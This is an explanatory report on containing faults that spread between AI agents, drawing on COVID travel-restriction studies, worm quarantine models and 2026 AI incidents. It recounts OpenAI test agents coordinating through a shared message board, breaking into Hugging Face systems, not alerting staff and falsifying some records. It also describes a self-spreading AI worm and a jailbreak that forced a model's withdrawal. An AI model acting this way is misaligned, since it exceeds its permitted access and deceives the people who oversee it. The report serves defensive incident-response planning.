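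Some security specialists doubt that the result generalizes well outside the laboratory. In *A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026), Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, accepts that AI-driven spread is a real and growing capability, but notes that companies have monitoring and authentication barriers that could dramatically change the outcome. A worm of this kind also has to move large model files around a network, which creates traffic that defenders could notice. In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, Trevor Horwitz, security chief at TrustNet, calls real company networks "messy" and says it is far from certain that a similar worm will appear in the wild soon.

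These objections are mostly about how many machines a copy can reach and how soon somebody removes it. Barriers between machines reduce that number, and monitoring speeds up removal. Together they could bring R below 1 in a well-run network, but the experiment included neither, so it cannot show whether they would.

Other specialists take the result more seriously. Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning told Goldman that it matters more than Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found many software flaws, because it required only an ordinary downloadable model. O'Reilly acknowledges that the argument about large files may not hold for long. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that small models may be only months away from copying themselves between internet-connected gadgets without human help, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart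 gadgets* (2026). Monitoring can also fail. In July, OpenAI agents operated inside another company's systems for days before anyone detected them.

### What small, artificial networks cannot show

An outbreak that starts with three of 30 agents can double only a little over three times before it reaches them all. That is too few doublings to show how a fault would grow in a company with 10,000 agents, where an outbreak starting with three could double more than 11 times. The straight-line growth in the experiments may be partly due to the small number of agents.

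R depends on how contacts are distributed among agents as well as on their average number. The AgentWorm simulation gives every agent five contacts, while real networks often have a few agents that deal with almost everyone. Suppose 90 agents have two contacts each and ten have 32, which keeps the average at five. If agents meet in proportion to how many contacts they have, the fault spreads as though each agent had about 21, because well-connected agents are more likely to receive it and then pass it to more others. R would be about four times as high as if every agent had five contacts.

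Other features of the experiments probably exaggerate the spread. Researchers refined the harmful text until it spread easily, which took 4,002 test runs for GPT-5.6 Luna, so an accidental fault would probably spread less easily. The main shared-file results also depend on a server that the attacker keeps running. In a test without one, on a different model, the fault reached 21 per cent of assistants. The 30-person networks were designed to keep outbreaks from dying out, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a real outbreak would die out.

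All the agents in a run used the same model, and no one was watching for anything odd. Zhang and colleagues expect spread to be slower in practice than in their tests, partly because people may notice suspicious requests and because operators change the default settings.

An operator can replace some of these assumptions with its own figures. Before any incident, it can count contacts by recording which agents read what other agents wrote during an ordinary week. Once a fault appears, it can expose isolated copies of its agents to the fault and count how many pass it on. If 8 out of 20 do, the chance that a contact passes the fault on is probably between 20 and 60 per cent. With five contacts per cycle, each affected agent would then pass the fault to between one and three others.

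## Acting before the fault has spread

A restriction protects only the nodes that the fault has not yet reached. By the time the authorities closed Wuhan, an estimated 7,500 people elsewhere in mainland China already had the virus, so the closure delayed the epidemic there by only a few days. Whether a restriction comes in time depends partly on the detection lag, which is the time from when the fault starts to spread until someone who can act recognises the spread. It also depends on how long the restriction then takes to put into effect.

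The number of affected nodes keeps doubling during any delay. In an epidemic that doubles every 4.2 days, a four-week lag makes the outbreak about 100 times larger. A fault that doubles every hour grows by the same factor in less than seven hours.

### Countries that acted before their first reported case

The five-week delay that Yang and colleagues found is the most direct evidence that early travel controls helped. They counted a country as early if it introduced any control, even screening, before it reported its first COVID-19 case. Of the 165 countries they studied, 90 did so, and 20 had their strictest controls in place by then. The first peak in cases came an average of 36 days later in the early countries than in the others (95 per cent confidence interval: 10 to 61 days).

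This definition favours countries that the virus reached late. A country with few flights from China and no reported case until mid-March had ten weeks to act "early", while one with a case in January had only days. The more isolated country would probably have peaked later anyway. Countries that tested very little had the same advantage, because they reported their first case late.

Yang and colleagues adjusted for population density and for measures inside each country, such as closing schools, but not for differences in travel links or testing. After adjustment, the time from 1 January to the peak was 1.22 times as long in the early countries (1.06 to 1.41), which would move a peak from day 100 to day 122. The results were largely similar when the researchers excluded Asian countries, where controls tended to be stricter.

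Deaths are a useful check because they depend less than case counts on how many people a country tests. Countries that acted early also took 1.23 times as long as others to reach their peak in deaths. But for countries that imposed their strictest controls early, the factor was 0.98, meaning no delay. That group had only 20 countries, so the estimate is imprecise (0.71 to 1.37). The study supports acting early, but a typical country probably gained less than five weeks by doing so.

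### Infections that nobody had detected

A country's first reported case is often not its first infection. Genetic differences between virus samples can show roughly when an undetected introduction happened.

*Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state* (Bedford, Greninger and colleagues, 2020) analysed 453 virus genomes from patients in the state. Most descended from a single introduction in late January or early February, around the time the US ban on travellers from China took effect. Health officials did not discover local spread until the end of February. If cases doubled every 4.2 days, one infection could have become about 100 by then.

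In *The emergence of SARS-CoV-2 in Europe and North America*, Worobey, Pekar and colleagues (2020) concluded that quick action stopped the early introductions that officials found in Germany and the United States from becoming established. Later introductions from China, not those early cases, started the first sustained outbreaks in Italy and Washington State. A government that watched only its known cases in early February could reasonably have believed the virus was under control.

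Someone responding to an AI incident should expect the same problem. If monitoring has a one in ten chance of catching each affected agent, an average of about ten agents will have the fault by the time it catches the first. Restricting only that agent will therefore usually miss most of the affected agents.

### How quickly a computer worm had to be stopped

Computer security researchers faced this problem on 19 July 2001, when a worm called Code Red began copying itself between web servers. It infected almost 360,000 of them in 14 hours. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated the worm in *Internet Quarantine* to find out how fast a defence would have to react to keep infections below 1 per cent of vulnerable machines for 24 hours, in 95 out of 100 outbreaks. Their reaction time includes both detecting the worm and activating the defence.

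They compared two defences:

- **Blocking addresses:** every machine refuses traffic from machines known to be infected. This worked only if the reaction time was under 20 minutes.
- **Filtering content:** every machine refuses traffic that contains the worm's code. This worked with a reaction time of up to two hours.

Blocking each infected machine within the 20-minute limit keeps R below 1, because a machine took roughly that long to infect another. Each one tried ten random internet addresses a second, and about one address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine. But this defence has to find and block every newly infected machine, whereas a content filter can stop every copy of the worm once it has one sample.

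Faster worms left much less time. Against a worm that tried 100 addresses a second, even the looser goal of keeping infections to 10 per cent meant starting to block addresses within 3 minutes or to filter within 18. At 1,000 addresses a second, even filtering had to begin within 2 minutes. Such speeds were already realistic. *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2003) reports that the Slammer worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within 10 minutes in January 2003.

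These limits assume that every machine on the internet takes part. Moore and colleagues also tested partial coverage, using the two-hour reaction time that had worked against Code Red. When three-quarters of customer networks filtered their traffic, the worm still infected over 25 per cent of vulnerable machines within a day. Filtering by the 40 best-connected internet providers kept the infected share below 5 per cent.

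Even the top 100 providers could not contain the worm that tried 100 addresses a second. They covered 98.9 per cent of the routes between vulnerable machines, but the worm could still reach 18 per cent of those machines, however quickly the providers reacted. The number of machines infected by a worm that fast doubles about every 83 seconds without any defence, and would still double roughly every two hours, or more than 11 times in a day, with 1.1 per cent of routes open.

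An AI operator can similarly either suspend each affected agent or filter out the harmful text everywhere. Filtering should allow more time to respond, but Moore and colleagues assumed that the worm's code stayed the same. Agents often reword what they pass on, so a filter that looks for exact wording may miss many copies.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, also took part, but in a test setup with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately on a cybersecurity test, but they used a shared internal server as a message board.

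The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents, asking for a missing file |
| Late May | An internal team notices message-board activity and unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage and takes the server offline |
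| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents have a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best count of the agents involved. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The count leaves out May and June. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, none of the 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI's staff.

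More than 50 agents joined the new message board within a few hours of the first post on 8 July. That is over five doublings, so the number probably doubled about once an hour or faster. Growth then slowed, and some of it came from new agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July.

The alarm on 19 July came 68 days after the first message, but OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of the problem three times before then. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board and did not grasp its significance, although another team had seen agents using it in late May. Detection lag therefore includes the time a warning takes to reach someone with the authority and context to act on it, and a monitoring tool that raises an alert immediately does not shorten that time.

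The response on 5 July also shows that a cut achieves little when the cause of the problem remains. OpenAI repaired the server and revoked the agents' credentials, and rebuilding the server happened to erase the messages. But the main research model had been in training while the earlier message board existed, and the test still contained tasks that may be impossible. Of all the tasks, 22 per cent had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed. The agents had a new message board about a day after the tests resumed.

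Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had already detected the intrusion and responded. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to check whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about its own agents' role until about a week after the breach. Operators should make it easy for outsiders to report strange behaviour, because the first clear evidence may appear in someone else's system.

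Even after the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to start stopping the tests, and agents gained further access to its research systems in that time. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the main model's family by 23 July, but it then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been enough time to prevent it if someone had stopped the tests promptly. However, OpenAI refined this monitoring with hindsight, so it may be slower to recognise a different kind of incident.

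### The cost of a false alarm and the cost of waiting

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide, with incomplete evidence, whether to stop a test. Stopping it would have lost researchers some time and computing, but would not have interrupted a service to customers. When a restriction does this little harm, it can be worth imposing even if the alarm is probably false.

To compare the two costs, suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, and a monitor reports that ten of them may have a fault that doubles the number of affected agents every hour. Investigators need four hours to find out whether the fault is real. Blocking all messages between agents would stop the spread but cost $1,250 an hour in lost work. Repairing each affected agent costs $500.

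If the company blocks messages immediately and the fault is real, it has ten agents to repair, for $5,000. If it waits four hours, it has 160 to repair, for $80,000. Blocking immediately therefore saves $75,000 in repairs if the fault is real, but costs $5,000 in lost work either way. It saves money on average if the chance of a real fault is more than 5,000/75,000, or about 7 per cent.

The longer investigators need, the less evidence the company should require before it acts:

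| Time to confirm | Agents affected by then | Damage avoided by acting now | Cost of the block | Act if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 | $5,000 | $1,250 | 25% |
| 4 hours | 160 | $75,000 | $5,000 | 7% |
| 8 hours | 2,560 | $1,275,000 | $10,000 | 0.8% |

These figures assume that the block stops all spread. If it only slows the fault, acting early avoids less damage and the required chance is higher. The example also leaves out harm to other people, and counting that harm would usually lower the required chance.

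This reasoning does not justify a full block after every alarm. If the monitor raises one alarm a day and only one a year is real, each alarm has about a 0.3 per cent chance of being real. A four-hour block every time would cost $1.8 million a year to avoid $75,000 of damage. People would probably also start to ignore the alarms or turn the monitor off.

A narrower restriction can solve this problem. If the company isolates only the 100 agents that had contact with the suspicious ones, each four-hour block costs about $50 instead of $5,000. Acting on all 365 alarms would then cost about $18,000 a year, well below the damage avoided, provided those 100 agents include all the affected ones. The company can widen the restriction if it finds the fault in other agents.

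### Restrictions that start automatically

A person often cannot assess an alarm before the number of affected agents has doubled several times. Zou and colleagues proposed an automatic system based on "assume guilty before proven innocent". The system blocks a computer's suspicious traffic as soon as a detector raises an alarm, then lifts the block after a short time, even if nobody has inspected the computer. Because the block is short, a false alarm does little harm, so the operator can use a more sensitive detector.

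In one simulation, a worm like Slammer spread among 75,000 vulnerable computers. The detector took an average of 5 seconds to flag an infected computer, which was then blocked for 10 seconds. Infected computers therefore spent about two-thirds of their time blocked, which cut the worm's rate of spread to a third and lengthened its doubling time from about 10 seconds to 30. The detector also raised two false alarms a day for each healthy computer, blocking its normal traffic for a total of 20 seconds a day.

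The system slowed the worm but did not stop it. By the model's equations, half the computers would have the worm after a little over six minutes, instead of about two without the system. Automatic blocks like this are useful only if something else, such as automatic repair, happens in the extra time.

An AI operator could use the same method with longer blocks. The share of time an affected agent spends blocked is the block's length divided by the sum of that length and the time the detector takes to flag the agent. If the detector takes five minutes, a ten-minute block also keeps affected agents blocked two-thirds of the time.

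OpenAI has adopted a partly automatic approach since the incident. It aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is the opposite of what happened on 27 June, when staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests if nobody responds, and eventually wants severe alerts to trigger an automatic shutdown.

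Whether a restriction imposed within an hour is fast enough depends on the fault's doubling time. If agents pass a fault through shared files that they read about once an hour, the number of affected agents would grow by about 60 per cent in that hour. A fault that doubles every six minutes would grow a thousandfold in the same time, and only an automatic restriction could contain it.

An automatic restriction also depends on reliable information. During the Hugging Face incident, agents tried to hide what they had done. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it assessed, while OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs its monitors use. Operators should base automatic triggers on records that agents cannot change. They should also limit how much one alarm can shut down, since an attacker who learns what triggers the restriction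 could set it off deliberately.

### Restrictions agreed in advance

Automatic restrictions work within one company, but a fault that spreads between companies may require several of them to act at once. Moore and colleagues' best results depended on dozens of internet providers installing the same filter within two hours. Two hours is too short for the providers to negotiate who would pay, who could order the filter and which traffic it should block, so they would have to settle those questions beforehand.

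Governments in 2020 made many of these decisions during the emergency. The European Council agreed its common restriction on travel into the European Union on 17 March, about three weeks after countries began restricting travel from Italy. At the rate estimated for the early outbreak in China, the number of infections would double five times in three weeks. A trigger agreed in advance could have removed some of the delay, though negotiation may not have accounted for all of it.

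The trigger has to be something people can observe early. In simulations by Arino and colleagues, a travel ban lost most of its benefit if it began only after 11 cases had been detected. In Epstein and colleagues' model, travel restrictions triggered at 1,000 cases did not delay influenza's arrival from London. A threshold that seems cautious can therefore make the agreement nearly useless.

For AI systems, a workable agreement might require the operator to block messages between customers for an hour if three customers report the same unexplained instruction within an hour. It should name the people who can extend or lift the block, and substitutes for when they are unavailable. OpenAI's plans after the incident cover some of this. They include set severity levels that require a response, and clearer rules on who can pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart.

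Operators also need to practise imposing restrictions. Six days after OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of its research model, it found another version running. A rehearsal might have revealed that its list of versions was incomplete. Rehearsals also show how long a restriction takes to put into effect, so the operator can compare this with the doubling time it expects.

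## Choosing which connections to cut

An agreement to act quickly also has to specify which connections to close. A targeted restriction closes only connections to affected places, while a general restriction closes all connections. Targeted restrictions disrupt fewer people, but they fail if the threat is also arriving from somewhere else.

### Canada's restrictions on travel from variant hotspots

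Canada barred most foreign nationals in March 2020. From December 2020 it added restrictions on travel from countries where scientists had first found worrying new variants. In *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions*, McLaughlin, Montoya and colleagues (2025) used virus genomes to estimate the effect of these targeted restrictions.

The virus mutates as it spreads, so researchers can arrange samples into a family tree. A branch that starts abroad and continues in Canada marks an introduction. For each variant, the team built trees from up to 50,000 genomes, half of them Canadian, and repeated this with ten different selections of genomes. They counted both introductions that led to further sampled cases and single cases with no known descendants.

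To estimate how many introductions of the virus would have occurred without each restriction, the researchers compared introductions with the number of cases in the source country during the 6 to 10 days before the restriction, and assumed that this relationship would have continued. They then simulated 10,000 to 20,000 outbreaks per variant, with growth rates based on real Canadian outbreaks, to estimate how many cases the additional introductions would have caused.

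| Variant | Restriction | Introductions prevented | Diagnosed cases prevented | Compared with Canada's actual cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | UK flights suspended for 17 days | 97 (78 to 116) | 264,658 (247,620 to 281,697) | 86% |
| Beta | Screening and quarantine for travellers from South Africa, 61 days | 5 (−2 to 13) | 5,370 (4,438 to 6,301) | 29% |
| Gamma | Screening and quarantine for travellers from Brazil, 53 days in two periods | None | About 100 at most | 0.1% |
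| Delta | Indian flights suspended for 157 days | 903 (788 to 1,018) | 700,577 (68,551 to 715,641) | 140% |
| Omicron | Entry ban and screening for southern Africa, 22 days | 10 | 664 | Less than 0.1% |
| All | | 995 (841 to 1,151) | 971,371 (321,204 to 1,004,575) | |

The suspension of flights from India accounts for about 90 per cent of the prevented introductions and 72 per cent of the prevented cases. The restrictions that allowed travel with screening and quarantine achieved much less. Introductions from Brazil were slightly higher under its restriction than the model predicted they would have been without one.

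The lower limit for Delta, 68,551 cases, appears to be missing a digit. McLaughlin and colleagues also estimate that the Indian flight ban prevented 4,366 to 4,558 cases a day, or about 685,000 to 716,000 over 157 days. The total seems to include the same error, and its lower limit should be about 938,000.

### Why these figures are an upper bound

A narrower range does not make the estimate more certain, because the ranges leave out errors in the assumptions. McLaughlin and colleagues describe their totals as an upper bound if any of these assumptions is wrong:

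- Each introduction spreads independently, so extra outbreaks do not compete to infect the same people.
- The prevented introductions would have grown as much as the ones that occurred.
- The relationship between cases abroad and introductions would have stayed the same throughout the restriction, which for India meant five months.

In one passage the researchers call the same totals a conservative minimum, which is hard to reconcile with this list.

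The true effect seems to have been well below the totals. Canada had at least 672 introductions of Alpha, so 97 more would have been an increase of 14 per cent, but in the simulations they lead to 86 per cent more cases. An early introduction has longer to grow, so some gap between the two percentages makes sense, but this one is very large.

The travel data raise a similar doubt. The team estimates that the flight bans kept away 724 travellers from the UK and 5,148 from India. If the bans also prevented 97 introductions of the virus from the UK and 903 from India, about 13 per cent of those UK travellers and 18 per cent of those from India would each have brought it in. Either the travel figures omit many passengers or the estimates of introductions are too high.

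### A targeted ban depends on the source's share

McLaughlin and colleagues' comparisons between the restrictions are better supported. Bans worked best when the government acted soon after a variant emerged, while cases were growing exponentially in the source country and were still rare in Canada and elsewhere.

The Indian flight ban met these conditions only at first. It prevented an estimated 8,090 cases a day until the end of June 2021. The figure then fell to 1,526, largely because more of the introductions were single cases with no known descendants. Delta was also increasingly arriving from the United States and Europe, which the ban did not cover. About four-fifths of the benefit came in the first 70 days. The effect of the ban aimed at Alpha grew from 8,196 cases prevented a day in the first half to 19,910 in the second, as the UK outbreak accelerated.

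The delay formula helps explain the differences. If a country completely closes its connection to one source, the leak is everything that arrives from other sources. For each ban, the following table uses the share of earlier introductions with known descendants that came from the targeted source.

| Variant and source | Share from the source before the ban | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|
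| Delta, India | 95% | 4.3 doubling times |
| Alpha, UK | 50% | 1 doubling time |
| Omicron BA.1, southern Africa | 3% | 0.04 doubling times |

If Omicron cases doubled every three days, a perfect ban on travel from southern Africa would have gained Canada about three hours. Scientists discovered the variant on 19 November 2021, more than a month after it probably emerged, and by then it had spread widely. The United States was eventually the source of 72 per cent of Canada's BA.1 introductions with known descendants.

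A responder to an AI incident can do the same calculation with message logs. If 95 per cent of the harmful messages reaching a company's agents come from one supplier, blocking that supplier is a good first step. If the supplier sends only half of them, blocking it delays the spread by at most one doubling time, and the company probably needs to stop all outside messages. The calculation should use recent messages, because a source's share can fall within days or minutes once other systems have the fault.

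### Closing ten more hub airports

Restrictions can target the busiest places in the network instead of the source. Shi, Tanaka and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Travel restrictions and SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, using a model of 1,773 airports and 23,505 direct routes. By 26 February 2020, 80 countries and territories had restricted travel, and the researchers assumed this had cancelled 75 per cent of the affected direct flights. They then added restrictions at the ten busiest airports that the existing measures did not cover, including Beijing, Shanghai, Bangkok, Amsterdam and Madrid.

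The median change in the risk of importing the virus was almost zero, but by the study's measure, the risk at least quadrupled at a quarter of airports and fell almost to nothing at another quarter. The risk rose in Australia, India and the United States. Shi and colleagues suggest that passengers may have moved to other airports, which then became hubs themselves.

The study is weak evidence that reducing travel has no effect, because of how its model measures distance. Two airports are close in the model if a large share of passengers leaving one go to the other. An airport that cancels three-quarters of its flights on every route still sends the same share of passengers to each destination, so the model's distances do not change even though far fewer people travel. The model also leaves out travel by land and sea. The study is more useful as a warning that closing a hub can redirect traffic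 as well as reduce it.

### Quarantining the best-connected computers

Hubs look like a much better target in Wong and Tai (2026), *Targeted Quarantine Strategies Mitigate SIS-model Cyber Epidemics on Complex Networks*. They simulated a computer virus in networks where a few machines, the hubs, have many connections and most have only a few. Infected machines could recover and be reinfected. The table shows the share infected once each outbreak levelled off.

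| Defence | Share of computers infected |
|---|---|
| Basic protection | About 95% |
| Basic protection, with the best-connected 5% quarantined | 60–70% |
| 30% well protected, 40% standard, 30% outdated | About 70% |
| Good protection on every computer | 20–30% |

Quarantining 5 per cent of the computers worked about as well as giving strong protection to 30 per cent of them. But quarantining 1 or 2 per cent made almost no difference, and quarantining 3 per cent mainly delayed the sharp rise in infections.

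Isolating the best-connected 5 per cent of computers also interrupts much more work than isolating the same number at random, because in a large network of this kind they have more than a fifth of all the links. Even with them isolated, the outbreak continued at a high level. Good protection everywhere, which made infection less likely and recovery faster, reduced the outbreak far more.

Wong and Tai's quarantine was in place from the start, when none of the isolated machines had the virus. During a real incident, the best-connected nodes are often among the first affected, and a responder may not know which ones they are. The machines were also simulated computers rather than AI agents, but the shared-file experiments provide similar evidence for agents, since the assistants whose files others read most spread the fault furthest.

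The two hub studies differ because airline passengers can take another route after a closure, while the simulated computers had fixed links and could not replace a missing neighbour. AI agents may behave more like the passengers. After OpenAI took down the server that its agents were using as a message board, the agents had a new one about a day after tests resumed. An operator that isolates a busy shared folder should therefore watch for traffic moving to other folders and prevent agents from creating new ones.

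### What an AI developer can restrict

The developer of a hosted model can restrict it in several ways, and *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a framework for doing so when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. The framework covers models that people reach through a developer's own service, not those whose weights anyone can download.

| Restriction | What it cuts | How trouble can get past it |
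|---|---|---|
| Blocking users or groups | Access for particular accounts or addresses | People open new accounts or hide where they are |
| Approved users only | Access for everyone who is not on a list | Attackers take over an approved account |
| Rate limits | The number of prompts, tool calls, users or applications in a given time | A fault spreads in only a few contacts |
| Removing functions or tools | Particular outputs or actions, such as browsing the web or calling other software | The fault uses a function that remains |
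| Full withdrawal | Every use of the model through the service | Copies exist elsewhere, or the harm is already done |

These restrictions lower R in different ways. A rate limit reduces contacts. A filter that removes harmful text lowers the chance that a contact passes the fault on, and blocking an affected agent's account ends its contacts.

If harmful text spreads by email, the narrowest useful restriction might be to stop agents from sending email. Customers could still ask the model questions, and the developer would not have to identify each affected agent. Blocking accounts one at a time requires much faster detection, as it did with the Code Red worm.

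O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining the restrictions to suit the incident. In one of their imagined cases, groups of agents built on a company's model run a destabilisation campaign and steal trade secrets. The company limits the number of prompts per hour, but exempts customers it approved in advance, such as emergency services. In another, attackers get past a model's filters faster than the company can fix them. The company considers keeping access open for its approved customers, but withdraws the model completely because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

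By 2026 Anthropic was using several of these tools. It offered Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to approved partners. For Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, it added classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still can't reach the most dangerous abilities.

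Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. Without such records, a developer cannot tell which accounts used a harmful technique and may have to restrict everyone.

Developers still lack a common way to rate how severe a bypass is, though Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find it. A bypass that scores high on all four would justify a much broader restriction than one that exposes a single ability already available elsewhere.

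### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every user, having released them on 9 June. The two share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. After the release, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

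At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and one other model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The directive left American citizens free to use the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company suspended access for everyone. Customers could still use its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

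The cut also had to cover cloud companies that sold the models. An entry on Amazon Web Services' status page, copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), shows that Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke access for all users in all regions. The entry appeared at 01:26 UTC on 13 June, about four hours after the directive arrived.

The United States had also used nationality as a test in its January 2020 proclamation on travel from China. Border officers could apply that test because they inspect each traveller's passport. A developer usually sees an account, a payment method and an internet address, and none of these reliably shows citizenship. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have satisfied the directive, which also covered foreign nationals living in the United States.

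Access returned in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | A small number of approved partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | The government approves more than 100 US companies and agencies |
| 1 July | Users worldwide, through Anthropic's own products first | Restored for approved US organisations, with talks continuing on other partners |

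The partial return of Mythos on 26 June used a test that Anthropic could apply. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed access for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic therefore had to check each user's organisation rather than their nationality. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the approved organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure.

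The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing it.

The justification for the withdrawal is disputed. Anthropic argued that the technique was narrow and gave access to routine defensive work, and *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes its objection to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) mentions a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable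 5 voluntarily.

Anthropic could stop all access within hours, but it needed two weeks to produce a workable list of exceptions and slightly longer to produce a filter aimed at the technique. It might have kept some customers connected if it had verified their nationality beforehand. Verifying every customer would be expensive and intrusive, so it is probably more practical to identify in advance a few essential organisations that can stay connected during a withdrawal.

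We can't estimate from the withdrawal how much a restriction slows spread. The concern was that people would misuse a technique, and no fault was passing between copies of the model. Nobody published a count of how many people knew the technique before or after the models went offline, so the withdrawal's effect can't be compared with the fall in infected travellers after Wuhan closed.

### Exemptions and indirect routes

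Even a well-chosen travel restriction can fail to stop most imported infections if it exempts the people carrying them. Australia's bans on foreign travellers exempted its citizens, residents and some of their close relatives. *Should international borders re-open?* (Liebig, Najeebullah and colleagues, 2021) used arrival cards to estimate how many infected people came from each country between January and June 2020.

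They estimated that 6,003 infected people arrived, compared with 48,715 if Australia had kept its borders open, a reduction of 88 per cent. The reductions for individual countries varied widely:

| Country | Date of Australia's ban | Reduction in imported cases |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1 February | 94% (92 to 96) |
| Iran | 1 March | 33% (0 to 57) |
| South Korea | 5 March | 94% (92 to 96) |
| Italy | 11 March | 78% (69 to 86) |

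The ban on Iran probably achieved so little because most people arriving from there were Australian citizens or residents. Most arrivals from South Korea were foreign visitors, whom the ban could stop.

But the bans caused only part of these reductions. Far fewer Australians came home than usual, partly because airlines had cut flights. In February only 20 per cent of the expected number returned from China, and in March only 5 per cent from South Korea. A country with the same exemptions but more returning citizens would have had a much larger leak.

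Liebig and colleagues also calculated what each ban would have achieved if Australians had travelled home as usual. A ban on all visitors from the UK, starting on the date the first infected visitor was expected, would have reduced cases imported from there by only 35 per cent. The actual ban, which began six weeks later, would still have reduced them by 32 per cent. The exemption for Australians therefore limited the ban's effect much more than the late start did.

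Australia is an island where almost everyone arrives by air, which makes indirect travel easier to detect than at a land border. McLaughlin and colleagues note that when Canada suspended flights from India, travellers could still fly through another country and enter Canada after a negative test. The number arriving indirectly rose after June 2021, as the ban was losing its effect for other reasons.

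An AI operator should look for exemptions of the same kind. A company that blocks messages from outside but exempts its IT support agents may leave open the connection that reaches the most systems. Before imposing the restriction, it can measure what share of the recent harmful traffic came through the exempt accounts. If they sent 30 per cent of it, blocking everything else delays the spread by only about 1.7 doubling times.

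### Private networks, resellers and other models

Users can get around country restrictions on AI services, much as travelers can get around a ban on direct flights by taking an indirect one. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a computer in another place, so the user appears to be there. In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky looked at Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that hides users' locations, and found a significant rise in the use of tools for getting around the block.

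The rise in searches shows that people looked for ways around the block, but not how many succeeded. Estimating that share would require knowing how many people used ChatGPT before the block and how many of them kept using it.

People can also get around a block imposed by a government. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualised images of others without their consent. Internet providers inside the country usually enforce a national block, and users can bypass it with a VPN. Grok also works inside the social network X, so people can still use it there if only the chatbot's own website is blocked.

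A VPN can get a user around a national block, but it makes no difference if the developer removes a function for everyone, for example if xAI stops Grok from editing images of real people. National blocks are therefore better suited to enforcing one country's law than to containing a fault, which can usually cause harm from anywhere.

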